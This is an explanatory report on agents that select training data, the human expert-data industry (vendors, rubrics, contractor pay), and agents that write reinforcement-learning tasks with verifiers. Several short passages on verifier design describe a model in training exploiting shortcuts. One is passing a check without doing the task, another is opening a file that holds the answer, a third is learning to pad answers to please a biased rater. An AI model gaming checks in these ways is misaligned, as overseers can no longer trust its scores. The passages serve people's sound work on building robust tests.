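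The three sessions under this rule scored from 32.6 to 34.9 and averaged 34.0, only 0.3 points more than Claude Code scored without it. The rule therefore improved the best result more than the average. Another strict rule, which made the agent write down evidence and a hypothesis before each attempt, lowered the average to 32.9. People had decided which field's papers to summarise, required the agent to use them and ruled out the easy alternatives, although the researchers write that the agent found its winning policy "without human design input".

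### A rule for selecting pretraining text

AutoData, from the company Weco AI, applies the same loop to pretraining. A policy must select 14.4 million of the 553 million documents in the ClimbMix pool, or 2.6%. The agent can use each document's length, topic, format, variety of wording, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a small language model predicts the text. Meng and colleagues ran searches with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. In one set, the agents tried to lower the loss on unseen ClimbMix text, and in the other they tried to raise the CORE score.

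Each search had 200 steps. At every step, the system trained four models of 125 million parameters on a sample of the chosen documents, changing only the random seed. Each run took about ten minutes on one H100 chip, so a search needed

200 × 4 × 10 minutes = 8,000 minutes ≈ 133 GPU-hours

At $2 an hour, that is about $270. With the four runs in parallel, the search takes about 33 hours, longer than the "overnight" search the paper describes. All six searches needed about 800 GPU-hours, 1% of what the FineWeb team used for its experiments. They needed so little computing because the test models were small. These figures leave out the cost of running the agents and the work of calculating perplexity and the other measurements.

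The best policy for lowering the loss first fills a third of the places, about 4.8 million, with random documents. This random backbone keeps a broad range of text in the selection even if the scoring rule has a blind spot. For each remaining place, the policy draws three random candidates and gives each one a score:

s = d + p × (d + 1)/2 + l + r

Here d runs from −1 for repetitive wording to 1 for varied wording, and p runs from −1 for text that is hard to predict to 1 for text that is easy to predict. The last two terms, l and r, penalize an unusual length and an unusual number of characters per token.

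The factor (d + 1)/2 shrinks the bonus for predictability when a text's wording is less varied. Predictable text is often fluent, but it may also be a cookie notice that appears on thousands of sites. Suppose an article and a cookie notice both have p = 0.8. If the article's wording is varied, with d = 0.6, its bonus is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the notice has d = −0.8, its bonus is only 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

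The policy then subtracts part of the average score for documents with the same topic and format, so that a few high-scoring types don't crowd out the rest. Finally, it adds random noise to the scores of the three candidates and keeps the document with the highest total. The type of noise it uses makes a candidate's chance of winning proportional to eˢ, where s is its score before the noise is added. Candidates with scores of 1, 0 and −1 would win 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, so good documents usually win but weaker ones are sometimes kept.

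The selected set is close to a random sample. A third of the documents are chosen at random, and each of the others only had to beat two randomly chosen documents in a noisy comparison. The policy never examines about 94% of the pool.

### Comparing AutoData with random sampling

Meng and colleagues report that AutoData's policies outperform human-designed selection methods. They tested the best policy from each set of searches on models of five sizes, without further tuning. The table gives the loss on unseen ClimbMix text, where lower is better.

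| Selection method | 125M parameters | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.9484 | 0.8477 | 0.7806 | 0.7346 | **0.7055** |
| DataComp-LM classifier | 0.9954 | 0.8886 | 0.8202 | 0.7766 | 0.7499 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.9605 | 0.8638 | 0.7983 | 0.7545 | 0.7267 |
| RegMix | 0.9550 | 0.8529 | 0.7848 | 0.7401 | 0.7124 |
| AutoData, searched for low loss | **0.9475** | **0.8473** | 0.7802 | 0.7349 | 0.7065 |
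| AutoData, searched for high CORE | 0.9529 | 0.8474 | **0.7791** | **0.7334** | 0.7064 |

All three human-designed methods do worse than random sampling at every size, probably because ClimbMix was already clean. The test also favours random sampling, because the unseen text comes from ClimbMix too, and a random sample resembles it more closely than a selection weighted towards certain documents.

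Beating the three methods is therefore weak evidence for AutoData, and the comparison that matters is with random sampling. AutoData's largest lead over random sampling is about 0.2%, and at 1.3 billion parameters random sampling has the lowest loss. No single policy is best at all the smaller sizes either. The policy that did best on the smallest model does slightly worse than random sampling at 897 million parameters, so a search with tiny models can choose the wrong policy for a larger one.

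The CORE scores are a little more encouraging. At 1.3 billion parameters, the policy from the CORE searches scored 27.3 and random sampling scored 26.1. But that gap is about as large as the variation between runs, roughly 1.3 points, and none of AutoData's gains on CORE was statistically significant. At 537 million parameters, random sampling had the highest score. On this clean corpus, the agents' policies did no serious damage and may have helped slightly. Claude Code's much larger gain on raw web images suggests that agents are more useful before people have filtered the data.

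### Choosing with one test and checking with another

Curation-Bench reports results on the same eight benchmarks that guide the agent. AutoData tests its policies on larger models, but with the same two measures it used for the search. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used separate tests for the search and the final evaluation. Its agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, saw scores from a single benchmark. After the search, the researchers took the model that scored best on that benchmark and tested it on four held-out evaluations, whose results the agents never saw.

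The study had four tasks. In two of them, the agents chose 384 of 3,840 worked solutions for training a 7-billion-parameter model, once to improve its mathematics and once its programming. The other two tasks used a much smaller model. In one, the agents designed the reward for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and in the other they chose the order of those problems during training. Each run had either one coordinating agent with five strategies to try or three coordinating agents with fifteen strategies in total, and the researchers made three runs of each kind.

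The largest gain in the paper is on AIME 2025, a benchmark of 30 competition mathematics problems. A model trained on randomly selected data solved 10 problems (33.33%), and one trained on the agents' selection solved 14 (46.67%). A problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct. The share of all attempts that were correct rose much less, from 11.15% to 14.90%.

This result comes from the best of three runs, as judged by the search benchmark. The models from the three runs solved 12, 14 and 10 problems. The researchers trained only one model on a random selection, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance. Averaged over the four held-out evaluations, the best run gained 5.85 points in problems solved at least once and 1.71 points in average accuracy. The average gains across all three runs were 2.16 and 0.57 points, and one run scored slightly below the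 random selection on both measures.

The programming results are stronger. The agents saw scores on problems published up to March 2024, and the held-out set contained 441 problems published later. With three coordinating agents, the models from all three runs solved 31% to 32% of the later problems within three attempts, compared with 26% for random selection, a difference of about 25 problems.

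The history of the best programming strategy also shows agents learning from failures. Reviews of earlier selections suggested that repetitive reasoning in the worked solutions was harmful. One agent tried shorter solutions, and the score on the search benchmark fell from 44.9% to 42.8%. Another asked a language model to flag incorrect solutions, but it flagged none. The next strategy avoided both mistakes and scored 48.1%. It used a simple measure of repetition and replaced repetitive solutions with less repetitive ones of similar length.

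In the two reinforcement-learning tasks, the trained models solved more of the held-out problems at least once, but their average accuracy barely changed.

An agent that tries many strategies may find a good one even if it learns nothing from earlier attempts. To test this, Ding and colleagues ran a version of the mathematics task in which the agent developed each strategy without seeing the others' results. A model trained on this version's best selection solved 15 of the 30 search problems, compared with 17 for the full system's best. On the held-out evaluations, the full system led by 2.75 points, less than the 3.2-point standard deviation between its runs. Feedback probably helped, but a difference this small could also be due to chance.

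### Why later gains did not always carry over

In the mathematics task with three coordinating agents, the average score on the search benchmark, AIME 2024, rose from 47.78% to 54.44% late in the search. Over the same period, the score on new problems from AIME 2025 fell from a peak of 46.67% to 41.11%, still well above the 33.33% for random selection. Ding and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with overfitting to the search benchmark.

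A simple model shows how that can happen. Write the measured score of a strategy as

s = q + e

where q is how well the strategy works on problems of this kind in general and e is the error from testing on a few particular problems. Picking the highest s favours strategies with a high q, but also those with a lucky e. Early in a search the strategies differ a lot in quality, so the winner is usually better. Later the remaining candidates are all fairly good, and luck decides more of the contests.

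With only 30 problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points, as an estimate of performance on similar problems. Comparisons between strategies are more precise because they all face the same 30 problems, but the late rise on AIME 2024 was only two problems. High scores could also be partly luck, because the system compared up to 13 saved versions of each model, so a run with fifteen strategies could choose among as many as 195 models using the same 30 problems.

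Some of the later gains may instead have been real but narrow, since the selected data can teach a model methods that help with the 2024 problems but not the 2025 ones. The results don't show which explanation matters more. The second test also has only 30 problems, so part of the fall may be chance.

A larger and more varied search benchmark would reduce both problems, but it would make every attempt slower. With one coordinating agent, training and testing, including the wait for machines, already took 57% to 69% of the time per strategy, so computing power limits how thorough the search can be. Once researchers use held-out test results to improve the agents, those tests are no longer independent, and researchers need new ones to check the improvement.

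### What the agents could not change

In all three studies, people had already assembled the pool, and the agents couldn't add to it. In a separate experiment, Kang and colleagues let Claude Code have another model rewrite the examples it chose. With the best of three rewriting models, Claude Code scored 34.7 after 20 attempts, one point above its average with ten attempts at selection alone. In RSIBench-Data, a related benchmark, agents construct the training material themselves.

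The training recipe was also fixed, which makes the tests fair because only the data can explain a difference between two policies. But the best data can depend on how a model is trained, and AutoData's ranking changed when only the model's size changed. A developer would want to adjust the data and the recipe together, which makes the search much larger.

People also chose the measure of success. The eight benchmarks test how well a model understands images, so Claude Code's score went up when it dropped every conversation without an image. A company that also wanted its model to hold an ordinary conversation would have to notice that the benchmarks didn't test this and add a test that did.

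## The people who write and grade post-training data

The agents in those studies chose among existing examples. Many post-training examples exist only because an AI company paid someone to write them, and the writer is now often a lawyer, doctor or other professional. Models now do much of the simple labelling that this industry started with, yet spending on human data has risen sharply.

### How an expert task gets made

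An AI company notices that its model is bad at some kind of work, such as deciding whether a small business can afford a loan, and orders data from a vendor, which has to find people who know the subject. Mercor, now one of the largest vendors, started in 2023 as a recruitment service, and its founders built an AI interviewer that assesses applicants in 20-minute video calls, according to Contrary Research. Successful applicants sign a confidentiality agreement and often have to install software that tracks their working time. Managers refer to the AI company only as "the client".

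Suppose the expert is a former bank analyst. She writes a prompt that includes three years of accounts for a chain of bakeries and asks whether it can take on a loan of £2 million. She then writes an ideal answer, which the industry calls a golden output, and sometimes also the reasoning that leads to it. Finally, she writes a rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Notices that last year's profit includes the one-off sale of a building | +8 |
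| Correctly works out how many times profit covers the interest | +5 |
| Recommends a smaller loan or extra security | +4 |
| Gives the conclusion in the first paragraph | +3 |
| Uses a figure that isn't in the accounts | −10 |

During training, another model reads each attempt and decides which criteria it meets. If pᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

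R = max(0, Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ) / P

where P is the total of the positive points, here 20. An answer that does everything right except notice the building sale gets 12/20, or 0.6. If it also invents a figure, it gets 0.1. OpenAI's HealthBench, a public test of medical advice from 2025, uses this kind of scoring. Its rubrics came from 262 physicians, who wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

The ideal answer gives the model one response to imitate, while the rubric can score any number of new attempts. This helps explain why AI companies want rubrics more than raw text, which Mercor's chief executive discusses in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler.

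A reviewer then checks the task for vague criteria. For example, two graders could disagree about whether an answer "recommends a sensible loan." The reviewer also looks for good answers that the rubric would mark down, such as one that turns down the loan for a sound reason.

Some customers only want tasks that their current model gets wrong, so the analyst may have to rework the prompt until the model fails. This gets harder as models improve. But the task can't be so hard that every attempt scores zero. A rubric with several criteria makes that less likely because it gives partial credit.

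The vendor must also make sure that a person did the writing. Customers pay for knowledge that their models lack, and a contractor who gets the answer from a chatbot sells them something a model could already produce. Several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). The agencies that check for this manage more than 10,000 contractors, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). Time pressure makes using AI more tempting. One retail specialist began using chatbots after her managers cut the time allowed for a task from eight hours to three and a half.

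The vendor delivers finished tasks in batches. The AI company trains a model on a batch and checks whether the model improves, and the experts may have no work in the meantime. The company can then order more, reject the work, ask for a narrower specialism or decide it has enough. New instructions sometimes make each task take longer than the vendor assumed when it agreed a price. The vendor may then cut pay or push people to work faster.

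### Ratings, simulated offices and recordings

A preference rating is quicker to produce. The worker reads a request and two answers, picks the better one and often explains the choice. On some projects, workers give a score instead. In her Wired essay *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes rating a chatbot's replies to people's personal troubles on a scale of 1 to 5 and justifying each score. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* points out that much of this is editorial work, because the rater judges whether text is clear, accurate and natural.

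The AI company uses the ratings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a number r. A common assumption is that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A's number is higher by 1, the predicted chance that a worker prefers A is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the numbers to fit workers' choices. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read, so "human feedback" has always been largely automatic.

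A reinforcement learning environment takes far more work to build. In one kind of Mercor project, teams of consultants or bankers role-play a company, using special email accounts and calendars, and write a hundred or more documents for an invented business deal. A second team writes tasks set in that company and rubrics for grading them. Engineers may also have to copy the software the company's staff would use. Deeptune, a start-up Mercor bought in July 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to Foody (2026) in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

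Where possible, a verifier checks the result. If the task is to refund an order, a program can look in the simulated shop's database and confirm that the refund exists, that it is for the right amount, and that no other order changed. Someone should also try to pass the check without doing the task, because a model in training makes thousands of attempts and may well find any shortcut that a person can.

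In 2026 Meta also began collecting such data from its own employees, recording how they use their computers, including mouse movements and keystrokes, to train agents. The recordings show how someone found the right menu or recovered from a mistake, which a finished spreadsheet doesn't. They also capture real work, so employees don't have to spend extra time producing them. But they come without a rubric, so someone still has to work out what the employee was trying to do and whether it went well. They may also include private messages.

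### The vendors and their customers

Mercor's finances are the best documented. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

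Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the money passed on to contractors. Contractors get about two-thirds of it, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same report. So if Mercor pays contractors $400 for a task, it charges the customer about $600. The summary gives Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, as about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

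An earlier figure supports this split. In October 2025 Mercor said it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day, Business Insider reported, or about $550 million a year. Sacra, an investment-research firm, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue reached $760 million at the end of 2025, so contractors were getting roughly 72% of it. The two dates don't quite match, but this is close to the 73% that a 27% margin implies.

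The daily figure also averages only $50 per contractor. Mercor advertises hourly rates well above that, so many of the 30,000 must have done little work on a typical day. Foody's newer claim that more than five million experts are "getting paid" through the network should be treated with even more caution. Two-thirds of the revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $410 million, or $82 for each of five million people, so most of them must have earned little or nothing in those six months.

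Sacra most recently estimated Mercor's annualised gross revenue at $3 billion as of the end of October 2026. This is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and it comes from investors' research, so it isn't comparable with the $614 million in the company's documents. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier.

Surge AI grew large without outside investors. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing anonymous sources who had spoken to Reuters, reported that the company was profitable and that its revenue had passed $1 billion a year. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates annualised revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, mostly from about 12 AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The only figure for 2025, $1.4 billion, comes from Moreau's *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026), which gives no source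 for it.

Scale AI was better known than Surge but had less revenue, $870 million in 2024, according to TBPN Digest (2025). It had more than a thousand employees, compared with 110 at Surge. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive. Other AI companies then had reason to worry about sharing their plans with a firm partly owned by a competitor. Several stopped working with Scale, and Mercor picked up some of their projects. Turing began by supplying programmers and now sells coding data to OpenAI and others. Its revenue tripled to $300 million in 2024, Reuters reported in January 2025.

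| Vendor | Revenue | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | Company documents seen by The Information |
| Mercor | $3 billion, annualised | End of October 2026 | Estimate by Sacra |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion, annualised | 2024 | Estimate by Sacra |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 | Unsourced figure from Moreau |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | TBPN Digest |
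| Turing | $300 million | 2024 | Reuters |

Adding these rows up wouldn't give the size of the market, because they cover different periods and mix annualised estimates with money received. They also leave out smaller vendors, such as Micro1 and Handshake, and the outsourcing firms that employ raters and labellers directly. Sama worked for Meta and OpenAI from Kenya, iMerit has large offices in India, and GlobalLogic supplies raters to Google.

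Losing a large customer matters because there are so few of them. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a data breach in spring 2026 and hadn't returned by July, when Dina (2026) described Mercor's finances in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Dina also raised a possible conflict of interest in the Deeptune purchase, because Foody had personally invested in the start-up.

### Labellers and raters at the low end

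In January 2023 a TIME investigation found that Sama's Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling text for an OpenAI safety filter. Some of the text described sexual abuse and torture. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, so the workers took home between 11% and 16% of that rate. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered costs such as buildings, benefits and supervisors.

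Sama told creditors that it was liquidating and blamed lawsuits, as Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). It did not attribute the closure to software replacing cheap labelling.

Labellers in India also received a small share of the revenue from their work. In 2019 an iMerit executive told The New York Times that labellers earned $150 to $200 a month and brought in $800 to $1,000, so their share was about a fifth. In the Philippines, workers' main complaint was that they weren't reliably paid. The Washington Post interviewed 36 people in 2023 who had worked on Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale, and all but two said it had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work. Scale said that such problems were extremely rare and that it was improving its payment system.

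Workers in richer countries make similar complaints. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, workers from Portugal, the US, the UK, Argentina and Germany say that Outlier, another Scale platform, doesn't pay for most training and meetings. A language specialist in Portugal earned roughly the minimum wage, or less once the unpaid hours were included.

The most detailed US figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet branch of the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. The median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

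Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of all respondents were paid for such time. At the median, three unpaid hours a week would reduce effective pay to $13.60 an hour, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. The sample is small, and organisations that campaign for these workers chose the questions, so the percentages may not hold for all such workers in the US. The study still shows that low pay and unpaid waiting aren't confined to poorer countries.

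### Professionals with no notice

Vendors advertise much higher rates for specialists. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) found that recruiters were still offering professionals $100 an hour or more in November 2026. Mercor has paid poets $150 an hour, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 or more. A few jobs reach $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

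An hourly rate is a poor guide to income when work can end without warning. Between February and April 2026, Fowler got and abruptly lost work on seven projects across four platforms, according to her essay, quoted in Longreads (2026). A copywriter on another Mercor project had started planning a move to a new flat when managers paused the work after two days and then cancelled it. Some contractors also say they worked unpaid, with the tracking software off, because they feared missing the target time.

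In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta that had paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour to describe Instagram videos. It then invited them to apply for a new project, which workers recognised as the same job, at $16 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

Mercor says it tells people from the start that the work is temporary and gives them "as much notice as possible" when projects change. It argues that many complaints come from people who expected a full-time job. Its point about notice is partly fair, since a vendor may get little warning from its own customer. But the vendor can protect itself by recruiting more people than it needs, because contractors cost it nothing while they wait for work. Contractors also don't get sick pay or overtime. Confidentiality agreements make it hard for experienced contractors to prove to another vendor what they have done.

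Contractors have filed several class-action lawsuits against Mercor, arguing that it controls them so closely that the law should treat them as employees. Surge and Scale have faced similar suits. If the workers win, vendors will have to pay for more of the time they spend waiting, and human data will become more expensive.

### What models have taken over

Simple labelling was the first part of this work to be automated. In 2023 Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli gave ChatGPT and crowd workers the same instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by the author's position on an issue. ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a label from a crowd worker. The researchers still needed trained annotators to establish which labels were right.

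In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic extended automation to preference ratings, replacing human ratings of harmlessness with a model's judgements based on a short list of written principles. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using one of the principles and rewrote it. The team then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the trained model produced two answers to each request, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The team trained a reward model on 182,831 of these choices, but still used 135,296 human comparisons to teach it helpfulness.

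Lee and colleagues at Google extended the idea to other ratings in 2023. People preferred summaries from a model trained on AI ratings to those from the starting model about 70% of the time, and training on human ratings did about as well. The same year, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on which of two answers was better in 85% of clear cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. Agreement was high partly because the answers were easy for GPT-4 and the experts to judge. GPT-4 also tended to favour longer answers, so a model trained on its ratings could learn to pad its answers.

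For mathematics and code, a program can often replace the rater. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way in January 2025, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. People had written the problems, but no one had to grade the reasoning because the program checked only the final answer or ran the code. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, the competition problems that Ding and colleagues later used for their search, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

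Distillation also reduces how much people have to write. In 2022 OpenAI had about 40 contractors write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A year later, a group at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 instructions and answers for under $500, then trained its own assistant, Alpaca, on them. For Olmo 3, the Ai2 team made preference pairs without any ratings. The team took one answer from a large Qwen3 model and another from a very small one, and treated the large model's answer as the better one.

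Distillation can also beat direct training. When DeepSeek tried both on the same 32-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning alone brought its AIME 2024 score to 47.0%, while training on outputs from the much larger R1 brought it to 72.6%. But somebody has to build the stronger model first, and its seller may forbid customers to use its outputs for competing models, as OpenAI's terms did when Stanford made Alpaca. So distillation mostly saves money for developers who are behind or who want a smaller model. A company with the best model in a field has no better one to copy, which may be why Mercor's revenue comes mainly from the leading developers.

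Generalist raters have already lost jobs. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 annotators, roughly a third of the team, and said it would cut back on generalists and hire ten times as many specialists. The same month, Wired reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who rated answers from Google's AI products. Internal documents suggested that the remaining raters were helping to train a system that could rate answers automatically. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for employment conditions.

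### Why spending still went up

Automation lowered the price of labels that a model could supply, but AI companies still needed knowledge their models didn't have, which costs much more per item. By Gilardi and colleagues' figures, a crowd worker's label cost about 9 cents. An expert task billed at $600 costs the same as about 6,600 of those labels, so an AI company could buy far fewer items and still spend more.

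Automation also made each expert task more valuable. Before models could grade, people had to apply a list of criteria to every answer themselves. Now a model can apply it to thousands of attempts, at the cost of running the model. The analyst's four hours of work on the bakery accounts can therefore affect much more training than a written answer could.

Reinforcement learning also added demand. Programs could check code and mathematics, and models improved quickly at both, but no program can decide whether a legal memo is good. AI companies responded by paying professionals to turn their standards into rubrics. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the US alone, all with work that nobody has tested models on yet. He has an interest in making the market look large, but his customers' spending shows they see some of the same need.

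### Whether the harder work will last

Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Pathless Path's *Will you train the models for pay?* quotes him as saying he wouldn't be surprised if most high-end knowledge workers were training models within five years. Alternatively, models could take over expert work field by field, as they did with simple labelling, until there is little expert work left to buy.

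Total demand has so far grown as Foody predicts. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $3 billion less than two years later. Part of that growth came from customers Scale had lost, but Surge was growing as well.

Total demand can rise while demand for a particular skill disappears, as one contractor's case illustrates. He had a master's degree in linguistics and steady work for a year writing rubrics for questions the model couldn't answer. By late 2025 the model was finding the right papers on even obscure languages, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at most. Others on the project had the same trouble, and the project ended. When he looked for new work, vendors were asking for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. He had been out of work for five months when he described this.

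Pay is harder to interpret, because a surplus of applicants lowers it whether or not a model can do the task. Some rates have fallen, as they would if models were making specialists less useful. But when pay on the Meta project was cut from $21 to $16, thousands of people were available for the same job, and many professionals had turned to this work because they couldn't find other employment. Vendors advertised rates of $100 or more throughout 2026, which suggests that they still pay well for scarce skills, although an advertised rate doesn't show how many people get it or for how long.

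Mercor's forecasts suggest that it expects its business to change. 茄子 reports that the company expects AI start-ups and large companies in other industries to bring in more revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, and the model makers' share to fall below a third by 2030. It also expects its gross margin to reach 56% by that year. Contractors could then get at most 44% of revenue, down from about two-thirds now, so revenue would have to grow by about half to keep their total pay the same.

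This evidence suggests that models are taking over expert work one field at a time, and that AI companies have so far started buying data in new fields faster than they have stopped buying it in old ones. Revenue growth can't show whether this will continue. A better test would be how long AI companies keep buying data in each field, but vendors don't publish those figures. Whether it continues will also depend on how well AI agents learn to write training tasks themselves.

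The best argument for lasting demand is that every company has its own procedures, which change over time and don't appear in any public text. Foody expects much of Mercor's future work to come from these procedures. But a company doesn't have to hire outside experts to write them down if it can record its own employees following them, as Meta has started to do.

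## AI agents that write training tasks

An agent that writes a training task has to supply the problem, an environment to solve it in and a reliable way to check the answer. In 2026, agents could do all of this cheaply, but in the most direct test roughly 80 to 90% of the tasks they wrote were unusable, usually because they were too easy or too hard for the model to be trained on them.

### What makes a task usable

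*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents part of a data team's job. One agent, running on the Chinese model Kimi K3, wrote an office task about an engineer starting a shift at 07:00. Ten alert emails have arrived overnight, and the model attempting the task has to post a message in a Slack channel listing every incident that is still open and critical. Some incidents look open until a later email reports that they are over.

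A task like this is a folder containing instructions, a working environment (here a simulated inbox and Slack account) and a verifier. The task has to run, and at least one possible answer has to pass the verifier.

The verifier must also reject wrong answers. A verifier that only confirmed that a message had appeared would reward a message listing the wrong incidents. Luo and colleagues suggest listing everything a verifier checks, crossing out each check that a well-formed file of wrong values would pass, and seeing which checks remain. Even a strict verifier is useless if the model can open a file that contains the answer.

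The problem also has to be new. A model that has solved a task has nothing more to work out if only the names and numbers change. Finally, the difficulty has to suit the model in training, which should solve the task sometimes but not always.

Data teams check all this before training starts. A training run uses a whole batch of tasks and returns one score, which doesn't show how much any single task helped.

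### Why the difficulty has to fit the model

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p, and each attempt earns a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The average reward is p. Because R² = R when R is 0 or 1, the average of R² is also p, so the variance of the reward is

Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The quantity p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on a task, is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Many reinforcement learning methods learn only from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing from a task at either extreme. With n attempts, the average squared difference between one attempt's reward and the average of the others is p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1).

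Tasks near either extreme are nearly as bad. The last column shows how often a group of eight attempts includes at least one success and one failure, which is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ with n = 8.

| Chance of solving the task | Variance of the reward | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 34% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 34% |
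| 100% | 0 | 0% |

At a 1% success rate, more than nine groups in ten waste the computing time spent on them.

Luo and colleagues accept a task if the model solves it between one and four times in six attempts. They reject tasks solved five times, although the variance in outcomes is the same at five successes as at one. One reason to prefer the harder tasks is that they stay useful for longer as the model improves.

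The argument is weaker for rubrics, which give partial credit, and for supervised fine-tuning, where a task the model never solves can still help if someone else supplies a good solution.

### One new task in 45 minutes

For AutoDataBench, Luo and colleagues chose 24 tasks from existing test collections: eight each from terminal and software work, scientific computing, and business workflows. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model the new tasks had to suit, attempted each one six times. An agent then received one of the original tasks with records of the six attempts, and had 45 minutes to write a new task that would expose the same weaknesses. The agent could search the web and test drafts on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but couldn't call any other model.

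Each new task got a score:

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight disqualifying faults, such as a verifier that doesn't check the result, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task in one to four of six attempts, and 0 otherwise.

Quality depends on a hidden list of behaviours that Claude Opus 5 compiled from the original attempts. One example is settling a conflict between two documents by their dates, without checking whether one explicitly replaces the other. If the list has N behaviours and the new task brings out m of them, then

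quality = min(1, m / ⌈0.6N⌉)

where the brackets mean rounding up. With five behaviours on the list, three are enough for full marks. Luo and colleagues don't ask for all five because, in an early run, every task that brought out the full list was also a thinly disguised copy of the original.

Kimi K3's task about the overnight alerts shows how the score works. The original task was to find one customer's email and post a summary, and DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded all six times. It solved the new version twice. The new version had no disqualifying fault and brought out enough of the listed behaviours, so it scored 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it had brought out only two behaviours instead of the required three, it would have scored 0.67. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had solved it five times, the task would have scored zero regardless of the other two factors.

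Every agent wrote two tasks for each original, or 48 in total.

| Agent's model | Tasks in the difficulty range | Share of those that passed the gate | Average quality of the rest | Score | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90.0% | 0.967 | 0.184 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100.0% | 0.833 | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 14.6% | 100.0% | 0.952 | 0.139 | $10.49 |
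| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90.0% | 0.700 | 0.130 | $18.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0% | 41.7% | 0.931 | 0.097 | $4.81 |

No agent reached 0.20, mainly because 75 to 85% of the tasks fell outside the difficulty range. The rest usually brought out the right behaviours. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was writing tasks for itself, got the most into the range, with 12. But seven of those failed the gate because they stayed too close to the original, which is the easiest way to keep a task's difficulty.

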